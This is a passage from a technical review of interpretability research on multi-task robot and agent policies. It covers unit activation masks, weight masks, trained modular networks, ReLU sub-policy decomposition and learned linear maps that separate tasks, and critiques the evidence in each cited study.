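Both results matched the team's predictions, but the effects are small, and support of 91% to 93% is fairly weak. The effects are probably real, though, because support rose above 99% when the team ranked the runs within each kind of switch, which keeps switches with large rewards from dominating.

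The freezing result adds less evidence than it seems to. The largest group changes little during training anyway, so freezing it should harm performance less than freezing units that were about to change. The damage experiment is more informative, because the group's definition doesn't imply that damaging it should harm performance more than damaging other units.

However, matching the number of units doesn't match the share of each group that survives. In layer 1, 40 units are half of the largest group and two thirds of the others. In layer 2, the smaller pool has about 30 units, so the intervention would affect the entire largest group but less than half of the others. The comparison also shows only that one group matters more than the other, so random sets drawn from all live units would have helped.

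### A "self" or a shared backbone

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues define a minimal self as whatever stays continuous in the same physical agent while its behaviour changes. They don't claim that the robot is conscious. They argue that a generic shared backbone would also be stable but, unlike this group of units, would not help organise the body's actions.

Most people would call a set of units that all three behaviours use to turn sensor readings into motor commands a backbone, and such a set would organise the body's actions by definition. It would also persist across switches between behaviours, and damaging it would do more harm. None of the experiments gives a result that only one of the two readings predicts.

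The robot's body stayed the same across the three behaviours, but so did the flat ground, the physics and the layout of the inputs. The rewards for all three also penalised abrupt motor commands. The stable units might therefore keep the robot's movements smooth or track its contact with the floor. These functions would be useful in all three behaviours, but they are not obviously a representation of the robot itself.

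The walk-only robots had the same body and controlled it well enough to walk, yet they had no large stable group. The paper's view is roughly that their knowledge of the body was mixed up with their knowledge of walking. If so, the method detects whether shared and task-specific knowledge are separable, not whether the network knows about its body.

Changing the robot's body would better test whether the shared group represents the body. If the robot's legs became longer halfway through training while its task stayed the same, a group that represents the body should reorganise more than it does when the task changes. As a next step, the paper suggests studying robots whose bodies are repaired or extended. Until someone does that, "shared backbone" seems the better description of the group.

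The experiments with other robots support the pattern but do not establish what it means. The six-legged robot had 250 units per layer and learned the same three behaviours in six runs. The arm had four layers of 256 units and learned sets of three to five manipulation tasks, such as hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg, with three runs per set. In every case, the largest group was more persistent than the other units. In the arm, its size varied between sets of tasks, which would make sense if it contained whatever the tasks in a set have in common.

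### Earlier work on agents with several tasks

#### Active dendrites

*Avoiding Catastrophe* comes closest to the simple method of comparing activation frequencies, but it uses an unusual network. A single simulated arm learned ten Meta-World tasks at the same time. The network had two hidden layers of 2,800 units, and the units in the second layer had extra inputs modelled on the dendrites (branches) of brain cells. These units compute

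(*w* · *x* + *b*) × σ(*d*)

where *d* is the strongest response of the unit's ten dendritic segments to the task label, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Because the label is one-hot, each unit in effect learns a separate gain for each task. The layer then keeps the highest 25% of its outputs and sets the others to zero. Only the winning units learn from a given input, which should help to keep the tasks apart.

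After training, the team plotted how often 64 units from this layer were active in each task. Each task seemed to use a different sparse set of units, and most units were often active in only a few tasks. The team describes these sets as overlapping but distinct.

The plot shows that the active units depend on the task, but the small overlap is partly a consequence of the design. If a quarter of the units are on at any moment, the average unit's frequencies over ten tasks must add up to 2.5. So even if each task used a random quarter of the units, a typical unit would be fully on in two or three tasks and off in the others. Two such random sets would have a Jaccard index of about 0.14. The study reports no index to compare with this figure, and the 64 units are only about 2% of the layer.

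The network succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary ReLU network with slightly more weights. When the task was to pick up an object and place it, the rates were 47.7% and 17.3%. These gains are substantial, but the networks differed in dendrites, sparse weights and sparse activity all at once, so we can't tell which caused them. The study also doesn't plot the ordinary network's units, so we can't tell whether it shared more of them between tasks.

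#### The virtual rodent

Merel and colleagues trained a simulated rodent to jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a bowl-shaped valley, and tap a ball twice with the right delay. Its network had a recurrent "core", which received visual input and data from body sensors, followed by one to three recurrent policy layers that produced the movements.

To compare movements that occur in several tasks, such as running, the team computed a table for each task of how similar the network's activity was between different moments of behaviour, then compared the tables. This measures how similarly the tasks arrange the same movements, but it doesn't label individual units.

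Activity in the core differed greatly between tasks, while the policy layers encoded movements, especially fast ones, more similarly across tasks. An intervention supports the idea that the policy layers reuse movements. During the tapping task, the team overwrote units' activity with the average pattern from when the rodent naturally performed another behaviour. Doing this in the policy layers sometimes produced spins like those the rodent used to search the maze, but doing it in the core rarely did. The effect depended on the rodent's posture, so the pattern alone was not enough to produce the movement.

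Part of the difference between layers comes from how the network learned. The core learned only from predicting future reward, not from training on actions. Expected reward depends heavily on the task, so it isn't surprising that the core separated the tasks.

#### Household sub-tasks

In *REVEAL-IT*, Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied sub-tasks within longer household jobs in the ALFWorld simulator. They drew the policy, which had four layers of 64 units, as a diagram and marked the units that were active during evaluation. They then used a second network to pick out the weight changes that mattered most for the agent's progress.

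Researchers report that sub-tasks with related requirements overlapped more as training went on. For example, "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" both require the agent to know where the microwave is, and they share a region in the diagram. Less related sub-tasks overlapped less.

This observation is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. The diagram shows only the eight connected units with the largest weight changes, and the paper doesn't measure the overlap or estimate how much would occur by chance. The two microwave sub-tasks also follow one another, so they may involve similar views of the room. The agent succeeded in 80% of tasks, compared with 4% for ordinary PPO, but that result concerns the part of the system that chose which sub-tasks to train on, and it doesn't show that the overlaps are meaningful.

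### Do similar tasks share more units?

Limited evidence from agents and robots suggests that the answer is yes. Besides the microwave example, Merel and colleagues found that the last policy layer encoded movements similarly in the maze and tapping tasks, and in the maze and gap-jumping tasks. Each pair has movements in common, so the finding suggests that tasks share activity when the body moves in the same way, which needn't mean that their goals are similar.

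It isn't always clear which tasks count as similar. Opening and closing a drawer involve the same object and much the same reach, but the final movements are opposite. The results of Lan and colleagues include three pairs of arm tasks learned in turn, two of which consist of opening and closing the same object. For the four comparison methods that learned new tasks well, forgetting was 0.71 to 0.91 on those two pairs and 0.85 to 0.97 on the third, pressing a button and opening a window. This could mean that sharing an object protects a skill slightly, but the spread between runs was as high as 0.30, and nobody counted the shared units.

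The language-model study of 46 tasks described earlier gives clearer support, since it compared overlaps within and across domains and tested the difference by shuffling labels. A similar test could use the ten arm tasks in *Avoiding Catastrophe*. Three of these tasks (pushing, inserting a peg, and picking and placing) require the arm to grasp a small object and move it to a target. The test would check whether these three overlap more with each other than any other three tasks do. Ten tasks give 120 sets of three, so this set would rank first by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison should use the same reference states for every task, because the three tasks also lead the arm into similar positions, which could raise their overlap.

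### Which layers do tasks share?

In image recognition, people usually expect early layers to be general and later ones to be specialised. The four-legged robot fits this pattern, since its stable group was larger in layer 1. The arm does too, since its first layers generally changed less than the later ones. The rodent seems to show the reverse, with the most sharing in the layers closest to the movement output.

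A third result concerns the motor commands. An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025), in *Arnold*, trained one policy to control simulated muscles in 14 tasks, including reaching with a finger, rotating balls in the hand and walking. For the 11 hand tasks, they found the main patterns in which the muscles worked together, then measured how well the policy performed when its commands could use only a limited number of them. A few patterns from the same task were often enough, but the policy needed many more when the patterns came from all the tasks pooled, so the patterns were largely specific to each task.

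| Study | What it compared | Where tasks had most in common |
|---|---|---|
| Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | Groups of correlated units in successive policies | Mostly the early layers |
| Merel and colleagues | Activity during movements that occur in several tasks | The policy layers, more than the core |
| An and colleagues | Patterns of muscle commands over whole tasks | Not the output; possibly earlier |

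These results conflict less than they appear to, because the three networks solve different problems. The rodent's network has to identify the task from visual input, so some part of it must respond differently in each task. The four-legged robot's network produces only one behaviour at a time, and training changes its weights when the behaviour changes. Its first layer therefore never has to represent the task and can keep processing the body's sensor readings in the same way.

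The two studies also compared different moments. Merel and colleagues compared the same movements in different tasks, which makes activity in layers close to the muscles look alike. An and colleagues compared entire tasks, and pointing a finger requires different hand commands from rotating two balls, whatever the network does internally. Policies trained on one task at a time had similar task-specific patterns, which suggests that the tasks themselves largely determine these patterns.

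This may also explain why two studies disagree about whether smaller networks share more across tasks. Rodents with a single policy layer encoded behaviour more similarly across tasks than those with several, and Merel and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces a network to share. An and colleagues trained three smaller versions of their policy and found that the muscle patterns remained specific to each task. But if the task dictates most of the output, a smaller network can't share much in its output even if it shares more in its hidden layers. The studies also differed in method, since Merel and colleagues varied the number of policy layers while An and colleagues shrank the whole network.

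The muscle policy provides indirect evidence of sharing further upstream. After learning ten tasks, it learned four new ones considerably faster than a network with random weights, so something it had learned was reusable. The study doesn't identify the units responsible. In the underwater navigation network described at the start of this report, most of the few task-specific weights came from the task label, which suggests that the label is one place where differences between tasks may enter.

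### Training or architecture?

The four-legged robot gives the best evidence that training matters, because the same architecture developed a large stable group when it learned three behaviours but only tiny groups when it learned one. However, learning the behaviours in turn may not be the cause. There is no comparison with a network that learns walking, wiggling and bobbing together, with a label indicating which one to perform. If that network also developed a large stable group, the cause would be the variety of tasks rather than their order.

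The order of training can matter in other settings. The recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks had fewer specialised units when they learned the tasks one at a time, with important weights protected, than when they learned them all together. The protection is a likely cause, because it pushes the network to reuse weights that already serve an old task when it learns a new one. The robot's training had no such protection.

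The details of the robot's network architecture seem to have made little difference. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues saw the same separation with one to three layers, 100 to 250 units per layer, and ReLU, tanh or another activation function. This seems to conflict with the finding that recurrent tanh networks had few specialised units. One possible explanation is that units can be correlated without having an "off" state, so a method based on correlations can find groups in a tanh network that a search for task-specific units would miss.

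An and colleagues built sharing between tasks into their network's design. They describe each sensor and muscle to the network by adding vectors for words such as "right", "soleus", "muscle" and "length", so tasks that involve the same parts use the same vectors. When they gave each task its own vectors instead, average performance fell from 98% to 68% of the specialist policies' performance. This is unusually direct evidence that sharing helps, although it concerns how the inputs are described rather than which hidden units the tasks use.

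Other designs divide the network before training. *MoE-Loco* (2025) handles nine kinds of movement on two and four legs with a mixture of experts, in which a gating network sets how much weight each of several subnetworks gets. Because the designers built in the separate modules, their presence doesn't show anything about learning. But training can still determine which expert serves which gait, so it is worth measuring how much the gaits share experts.

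*End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses a network that passes body-sensor readings through two hidden layers shared by all gaits, then through a separate output layer for each gait, such as trotting or jumping. The inputs don't include a gait label, so on a common set of reference states the hidden activations would be the same for every gait, and every live unit would count as shared. Finding units that matter only for trotting would require checking which ones the trotting output layer gives weight to.

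## Dividing a policy by weights, activation patterns or subspaces instead of units

Thresholding activations cannot detect when two tasks use the same hidden units but different outgoing weights. Trotting and jumping, for example, differ only in these weights in a network with a separate output layer for each gait.

Units can be the wrong way to divide a policy for other reasons too. A unit's effect on the action depends on which other units are on at the same moment, but a mask averages over those moments. Two computations may also be separable even if both use every unit in a layer, because each combines the units differently. The alternatives need different inputs and divide the policy into different kinds of parts.

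| Pieces | Input | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A frozen network and data from one task | Which weights the network can lose and still do the task | A mask over weights for each task |
| Modules | A policy trained to have few, short connections | Which units have strong connections and correlated outputs | Groups of units |
| Activation patterns | A frozen ReLU network | What the network computes if some units stay on or off | Sub-policies |
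| Subspaces | Hidden activity and correct outputs for two tasks | A rotation or other linear map that separates the tasks | A set of directions for each task |

### Masks over weights

Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 2*d* + 3*f*), where *d* is the distance to the block and *f* is the force on the fingertips. *f* is zero while the arm reaches, and *d* is zero while it grasps. The unit is on in both tasks, so it counts as shared. But reaching uses only the weight of 2 and grasping only the weight of 3, so the tasks share none of its incoming weights.

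Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, make the same point by comparing units to wires, which can carry signals for unrelated computations. Their method looks for the weights that a task needs:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose a target task.
2. Give each weight *w*ᵢ a learnable number *l*ᵢ. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability of keeping the weight, which starts at 0.9.
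3. Keep or remove each weight at random according to its probability, and run the network on the target task.
4. Adjust the numbers *l*ᵢ to reduce the error, with a penalty that favours removing weights.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Each weight is either kept (1) or removed (0), and the jump between these values has no useful gradient. The method therefore computes the network's output with the 0-or-1 values but adjusts *l*ᵢ using the gradient of a smooth version of the jump.

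The mask contains only zeros and ones because intermediate values could rescale the weights and create a function that the network didn't already have. A binary mask reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since choosing which weights to delete is a form of training. Training a mask on an untrained copy of the network would show how much the mask can achieve without trained weights.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They then trained a mask on the first pair and tested both the mask and its inverse, which keeps only the weights the mask removes.

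| Weights kept | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for the first pair | 100% | 1% |
| Inverse of that mask | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. In another network, which added or multiplied numbers that arrived through the same inputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. If this holds for robots, two otherwise dissimilar tasks that use the same arm may share many weights, while similar movements of the left and right arms may share few. These were supervised tasks, so for policies this is only a hypothesis.

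Spare capacity also seems to affect how much tasks reuse each other's weights. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of different pixel orders. After each task, the team froze the weights that task used. Later tasks reused few of the frozen weights until the free ones ran out.

Overlap is as hard to interpret for weights as for units. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard index of the two masks couldn't exceed 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used every weight that addition did. Csordás and colleagues mostly rely on changes in performance instead, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect.

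The kind of error the damaged network makes is also informative. After losing the weights that only the "airplane" class needed, an image classifier labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. A robot's errors could be just as informative, since an arm that pushes the block after losing its grasping weights has failed differently from one that stops moving.

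### Weight masks in the underwater vehicle

Liu and colleagues applied this kind of mask to the underwater network and to a simpler grid world, in which an agent collects objects of one of four colours. Each weight is multiplied by

*m*ᵢ = 1 if σ(*l*ᵢ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

and training minimises

average of (*Q* − *Q*′)² + λ Σ σ(*l*ᵢ)

where *Q* is the full network's value estimate for an action and *Q*′ is the masked network's. The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty favours removing weights. The biases stay as they are. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the result, because the penalty ignores the size of the weights.

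| | Grid world | Underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights that all tasks share | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights that start at a label input | 81.25% | 85.46% |

Liu and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the network relies on the label to tell tasks apart. It probably does, but the method almost guarantees this figure. While the crab mask is being trained, the crab label is always 1 and the other labels are always 0. The weights from the other labels don't affect the output, so only the penalty acts on them, and it pushes them out of the mask. A label's weights can therefore hardly remain in another task's mask.

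The task-specific weights elsewhere are more informative. They make up only about 0.2% of the remaining weights in the underwater network and 0.3% in the grid world.

One explanation is that the tasks share nearly all of their computation. Another is that the underwater network didn't distinguish the tasks very well. Liu and colleagues note that it tended towards a suboptimal policy and performed about equally on all tasks, and that the masked networks did about as well on other tasks as on their own. If a network does much the same thing under every label, its masks will be nearly identical. This can't be the whole story, because the grid-world masks were almost as similar, and most of those networks did best on their own task. (The one for blue objects was less consistent.)

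The percentages also depend on λ and on what the masked network has to preserve. Here it has to reproduce the full network's value for every action, not just choose the same action, which probably keeps more weights in every mask. Testing other values of λ would show whether the share of task-specific weights stays near 1.5%. Liu and colleagues propose removing label weights at random from the full network, which would directly test how much the policy depends on them.

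Weight masks and activation masks can give different results without either being wrong. A single weight from the task label can turn a unit off in most of a task's states. The unit would then count as inactive in that task under a frequency cutoff, while the tasks' weight masks might differ in only one entry.

The underwater result suggests that few units are useful in one task and always off in another. If a unit were off in every state sampled under one label, none of its weights would affect the output there, and the penalty would tend to remove them all from that label's mask. Yet 98% of the remaining weights are present in every mask. Recording activations would be an easy way to check this. Liu and colleagues did find units that had lost most of their weights, and they suggest pruning whole units next.

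### Training a policy to form modules

Instead of searching an ordinary network for a division, one can train the network so that a division is easy to find. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this for small policies with two hidden layers of 32 units. They gave every unit a position on a plane and added a penalty on long connections to the training loss:

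λ Σ log((*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*ₛ)|*w*ᵢⱼ| + 1)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between units *i* and *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and *d*ₛ is a constant that adjusts the influence of distance. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total. If the distance factor is 1, two weights of size 1 add 2 log 2, or 1.39, to the penalty, while one weight of size 2 adds log 3, or 1.10. At regular intervals, the most strongly connected units swap places within their layer if this lowers the penalty. After training, the team deleted the smallest weights and trained the policy a little longer without the penalty.

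The next step finds the modules. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to find communities in networks, groups units whose connections to each other are stronger than chance would produce. Soligo and colleagues ran it once on the weights and once on the correlations between the units' outputs. They then merged neighbouring groups in the weight-based division as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One measures how well the two divisions agree. The other is isolation, which for a single module is

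(weight inside the module) / (weight inside + weight crossing its border)

using absolute values.

The policies had to reach one of two keys on a small grid, or reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles in two or three dimensions. The modules corresponded to directions of movement, such as left and right or up and down, so they divided a single task into parts rather than separating different tasks. In the policies that had to find the right key, both modules needed the input that identified it and kept using it.

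To test the modules, the team replaced all the parameters of one module with −50. In a three-dimensional obstacle policy, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a key-finding policy, it cut up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty during training, the modules separated less cleanly, and disabling the two modules cut their respective moves by 91% and 42%.

Part of this effect is unsurprising, because if a module includes the outputs for up and down, large negative weights into those outputs will stop the policy from choosing them, whatever the hidden units do. The better evidence is that the rest of the policy kept working. In the obstacle tasks, the agent succeeded less often with a module disabled, but the proportion of its moves that ended in failure didn't rise.

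Reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more harm than disabling the module. In the three-dimensional policy, the average return fell by 73% after reversal and by 36% after disabling. Reversal made the agent move the wrong way along one axis, while disabling only stopped it from moving along that axis. An analyst who measured only the return might therefore think the reversed module was more important than it is.

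By the time the modules appeared, returns had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks, though by only 0.8% in the key task. But the networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters, which makes them much easier to read. In a policy for the video game Pong, the team could see from the sparse network that the agent relied heavily on its opponent's position. They retrained it without that input, with little loss of performance.

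This approach suits engineers who can still choose how to train a policy. It can't show how an existing policy divides its work, because the penalty may have created the division. The tasks are also easy to separate, since each input coordinate matters mostly for moves along the same axis. A robot arm whose joints all affect the gripper's position would be a harder test.

### Sub-policies from activation patterns

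A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the network therefore computes a linear function of its inputs, up to the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Consider an invented policy with two hidden units, where *d* is the distance to the block and *g* is how far the gripper is open:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*d* − 0.4)

*h*₂ = max(0, *g* − 0.3)

*y* = 2*h*₂ − 3*h*₁ − 0.1

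The arm closes its gripper if *y* is positive and moves forward otherwise. Each of the four on/off patterns has its own formula for *y*.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Where the pattern occurs | *y* | If the arm used this formula everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | near the block, gripper nearly closed | −0.1 | it would never close the gripper |
| on | off | far away, gripper nearly closed | 1.1 − 6*d* | it would close within about 0.18 of the block |
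| off | on | near the block, gripper open | 2*g* − 0.7 | it would close whenever the opening exceeded 0.35 |
| on | on | far away, gripper open | 2*g* − 6*d* + 0.5 | it would close when *g* exceeded 3*d* − 0.25 |

The last column treats each formula as a separate policy. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) uses such sub-policies as candidate skills that an agent could reuse in a new task.

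The sub-policies form a tree. The root is the full policy, and its two branches fix *h*₁ as off or on. Each branch then splits in the same way on *h*₂. A unit fixed as on outputs its weighted sum even when the sum is negative. For example, fixing *h*₁ as on and leaving *h*₂ free to switch gives the sub-policy *y* = 2*h*₂ − 6*d* + 1.1.

Every node of the tree is a sub-policy. The tree above has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes, and a network with *n* units in one hidden layer has

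1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

This count assumes one fixed order of the units. Also counting the order that starts with *h*₂ adds two sub-policies in which *h*₂ is fixed and *h*₁ is free, for a total of nine. Across all orders, *n* units give 3ⁿ sub-policies, because each unit can be fixed as off, fixed as on or left free. A layer of ten units has 2,047 sub-policies in one order and 59,049 across all orders. With 64 units, even one order gives about 4 × 10¹⁹, which is why Alikhasi and Lelis used small networks.

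#### Choosing which sub-policies to reuse

A sub-policy chooses one action at a time. Alikhasi and Lelis turn it into an option, a longer course of action that an agent can select as if it were a single action. The option follows the sub-policy for a fixed number of steps. Each number of steps, up to the length of the longest recorded solution, gives a separate candidate option.

They keep the options that would help an agent that chooses at random, which is roughly how an untrained network behaves. The measure is the Levin loss, the expected number of steps before random choices reproduce a known solution:

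*L* = *T* × (*A* + *O*)ᴹ

where *T* is the number of steps in the solution, *A* is the number of basic actions, *O* is the number of options, and *M* is the smallest number of decisions that produces the solution.

Suppose a solution has 12 steps and there are three basic actions. Without options, the loss is 12 × 3¹², or about 6.4 million. An option that covers eight of the steps reduces the 12 decisions to five, and the loss falls to 12 × 4⁵ = 12,288. But an option that covers none of them adds a choice at every step, so the loss rises to 12 × 4¹², or about 201 million. The method adds options one at a time, most helpful first, until the loss stops falling. It tests options from some tasks on solutions to others, so that an option that only replays one solution won't look useful.

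The agents first learned to cross small grids with a single wall, then had to find a goal in a larger grid with four rooms. Several methods did well when the goal was in the same room as the agent, but when it was in a non-adjoining room, only the agent with options from sub-policies learned the optimal policy. In one such episode, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10.

Alikhasi and Lelis also made options from whole policies and selected them in the same way. These options were less effective on the harder tasks, which suggests that parts of a policy can transfer better than the whole. But splitting a policy also gives the selection step many more candidates. A fairer control would select from an equally large set of arbitrary variants of the policy, such as copies with small random changes to the weights.

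The sub-policies may not match what a person would call a skill. In a second domain, where each move requires a particular sequence of actions, one option was short and useful in many situations. Using it twice could move the agent up, or it could complete a move to the left and begin a move up. The method aims to find pieces that shorten the search for a solution, rather than the parts of the network used for reaching or grasping.

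### One pattern per state, one mask per task

An activation pattern is a list of zeros and ones that shows which units are on in one state. An activation mask has the same form, but it shows which units are on often enough across a whole task, and that combination may never occur in any single state.

Two tasks can have identical masks but no activation pattern in common. Suppose that in reaching, the invented policy has only *h*₁ on in half of the states and only *h*₂ on in the other half. In placing, both units are on in half of the states and off in the rest. Each unit has an activation frequency of 0.5 in both tasks, so at a threshold of 0.2 the masks are identical and the Jaccard index is 1, even though the policy uses none of the same formulas for *y* in the two tasks.

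With many units, few patterns occur often enough to compare directly, so the analyst has to look at which units are on together. In the example, the on/off states of *h*₁ and *h*₂ have a correlation of −1 in reaching and 1 in placing. A layer of 64 units has 2,016 pairs of units, so computing these correlations takes little extra work once the activations are saved. Counting how many units differ between a reaching state and a placing state, then averaging over all such pairs of states, would miss this difference. That average depends only on how often each unit is on, which the masks already summarise.

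### Two computations in the same two units

Patterns still treat each unit as a separate switch. But a quantity that the policy needs may not be in any single unit. Suppose *a* is a quantity that matters only for reaching and *b* is one that matters only for placing, and two units output

*h*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√2

*h*₂ = (*a* − *b*)/√2

If *a* varies only in reaching and *b* varies by the same amount but only in placing, each unit varies equally in both tasks. Their fractional task variance is zero, so both look fully shared.

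The next layer can nevertheless recover each quantity exactly:

*a* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2

*b* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2

Geometrically, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees (and flips one of them).

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, then *h*₁ = 2.12 and *h*₂ = 0.71. Setting *h*₁ to zero makes the next layer recover 0.5 for *a* and −0.5 for *b*, which damages both tasks. Removing *h*₂ also damages both. If the analyst instead rotates the activity, sets *a* to zero and rotates back, the units output 0.71 and −0.71. The next layer then recovers 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so reaching is damaged but placing is not.

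A rotation works here because *a* and *b* lie along perpendicular directions. If a layer represented *a* along the direction (1, 0) and *b* along (0.8, 0.6), no rotation could give each quantity its own axis. A general linear map could, because it can also stretch and skew the axes.

### Learning the directions

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes a method that learns a map from a recurrent network's activity on two tasks to new coordinates, which are split into a part for task *A*, a part for task *B* and a remainder. The map is trained so that a linear readout can produce the correct output for *A* from the first part alone, and for *B* from the second part alone.

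This objective requires each part to be sufficient for its task, but not that the other task can do without it. The study tests that separately on new trials. It removes one part at every time step, maps the rest back to the original units and lets the network continue. It then combines the results into a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the removals should harm, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the drops on the tasks they should spare. The index is the smaller of *S*₁ and *S*₂ minus the larger of *C*₁ and *C*₂.

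For the invented success rates in the earlier removal test, the index is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 in the true double dissociation, 0.54 − 0.47 = 0.07 when every removal damaged both tasks, and 0.01 when the units were redundant. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the tasks depend on the same parts or that neither removal had much effect, so the separate drops are needed to distinguish the two cases.

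The main comparison used the two unrelated tasks from the study's unit-removal test: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The table's first row gives the scores from that test.

| Pieces removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
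| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing directions therefore revealed a division that removing units had missed.

A more flexible map has more ways to succeed, so the map itself might create the division. Training also favors the flexible maps, because it starts each rotation from the division into units and each general map from a learned rotation, then keeps the best version found during training.

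The controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the result. Learned linear maps had an average index of 0.26 in ten tanh networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts had an index of about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.01.

The accuracies behind the index also show what the division leaves out. Guessing would give 50%.

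| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion directions | 51% | 84% |
| Colour directions | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Removing the remainder damaged both tasks about equally, so the remainder presumably contains something that both use. It is therefore worth examining, rather than discarding, when looking for shared parts of a policy.

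In the same networks, a direction could predict a signal well without being necessary for accuracy. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for more than three quarters of that signal's variance, as did the corresponding direction for colour. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The damage became clearly selective only when the maps included about 15 directions per task.

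#### Only unrelated tasks came apart

The study also tried two pairs of tasks that share computations. In one pair, both tasks required comparing two stimuli, but one added a delay. In the other, one task required the network to ignore an additional set of stimuli. The table gives the highest index that any general linear map achieved.

| Pair of tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
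| No computation in common | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| One task adds a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| One task adds stimuli to ignore | 0.05 | 0.00 |

This result is reassuring, because a map that could separate any two tasks would be useless. It also limits how much separation to expect in robots. Reaching for a block and reaching for a shelf probably resemble the related pairs more than the unrelated one, because both move the same arm to a target. A low score would then be correct, and it would be a mistake to look for a cleaner division.

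#### What this means for ReLU policies

The study tested recurrent networks trained on correct answers, not ReLU policies trained by reward. Softplus is close to ReLU, so the score of 0.59 suggests that activation masks, which choose whole units, may capture most of the division between two tasks that have little in common. The rotation still scored higher, at 0.73, so some of the separation probably lies in combinations of units even for such tasks.

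A ReLU policy may not divide neatly into units. As with tanh policies, when a search finds no task-specific units, the tasks may still use separate directions across the same units.

Applying the method to a policy would require a correct output for every recorded state, and the policy's own actions could serve as those outputs. The method also separates only the two tasks the analyst chooses. Directions that separate reaching from placing may not separate either task from pushing, and the method won't show how many skills the policy has.

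Removing a direction from a ReLU layer can also produce values that the layer could never output. In the rotation example, removing *a* left *h*₂ at −0.71, but ReLU outputs are never negative. The next layer never received such values in training, so some of the damage may come from the strange input instead of the missing information. Replacing the direction with its average value should reduce the problem. As with units, the test also needs a comparison with removing random sets of directions that change the activity by the same amount.
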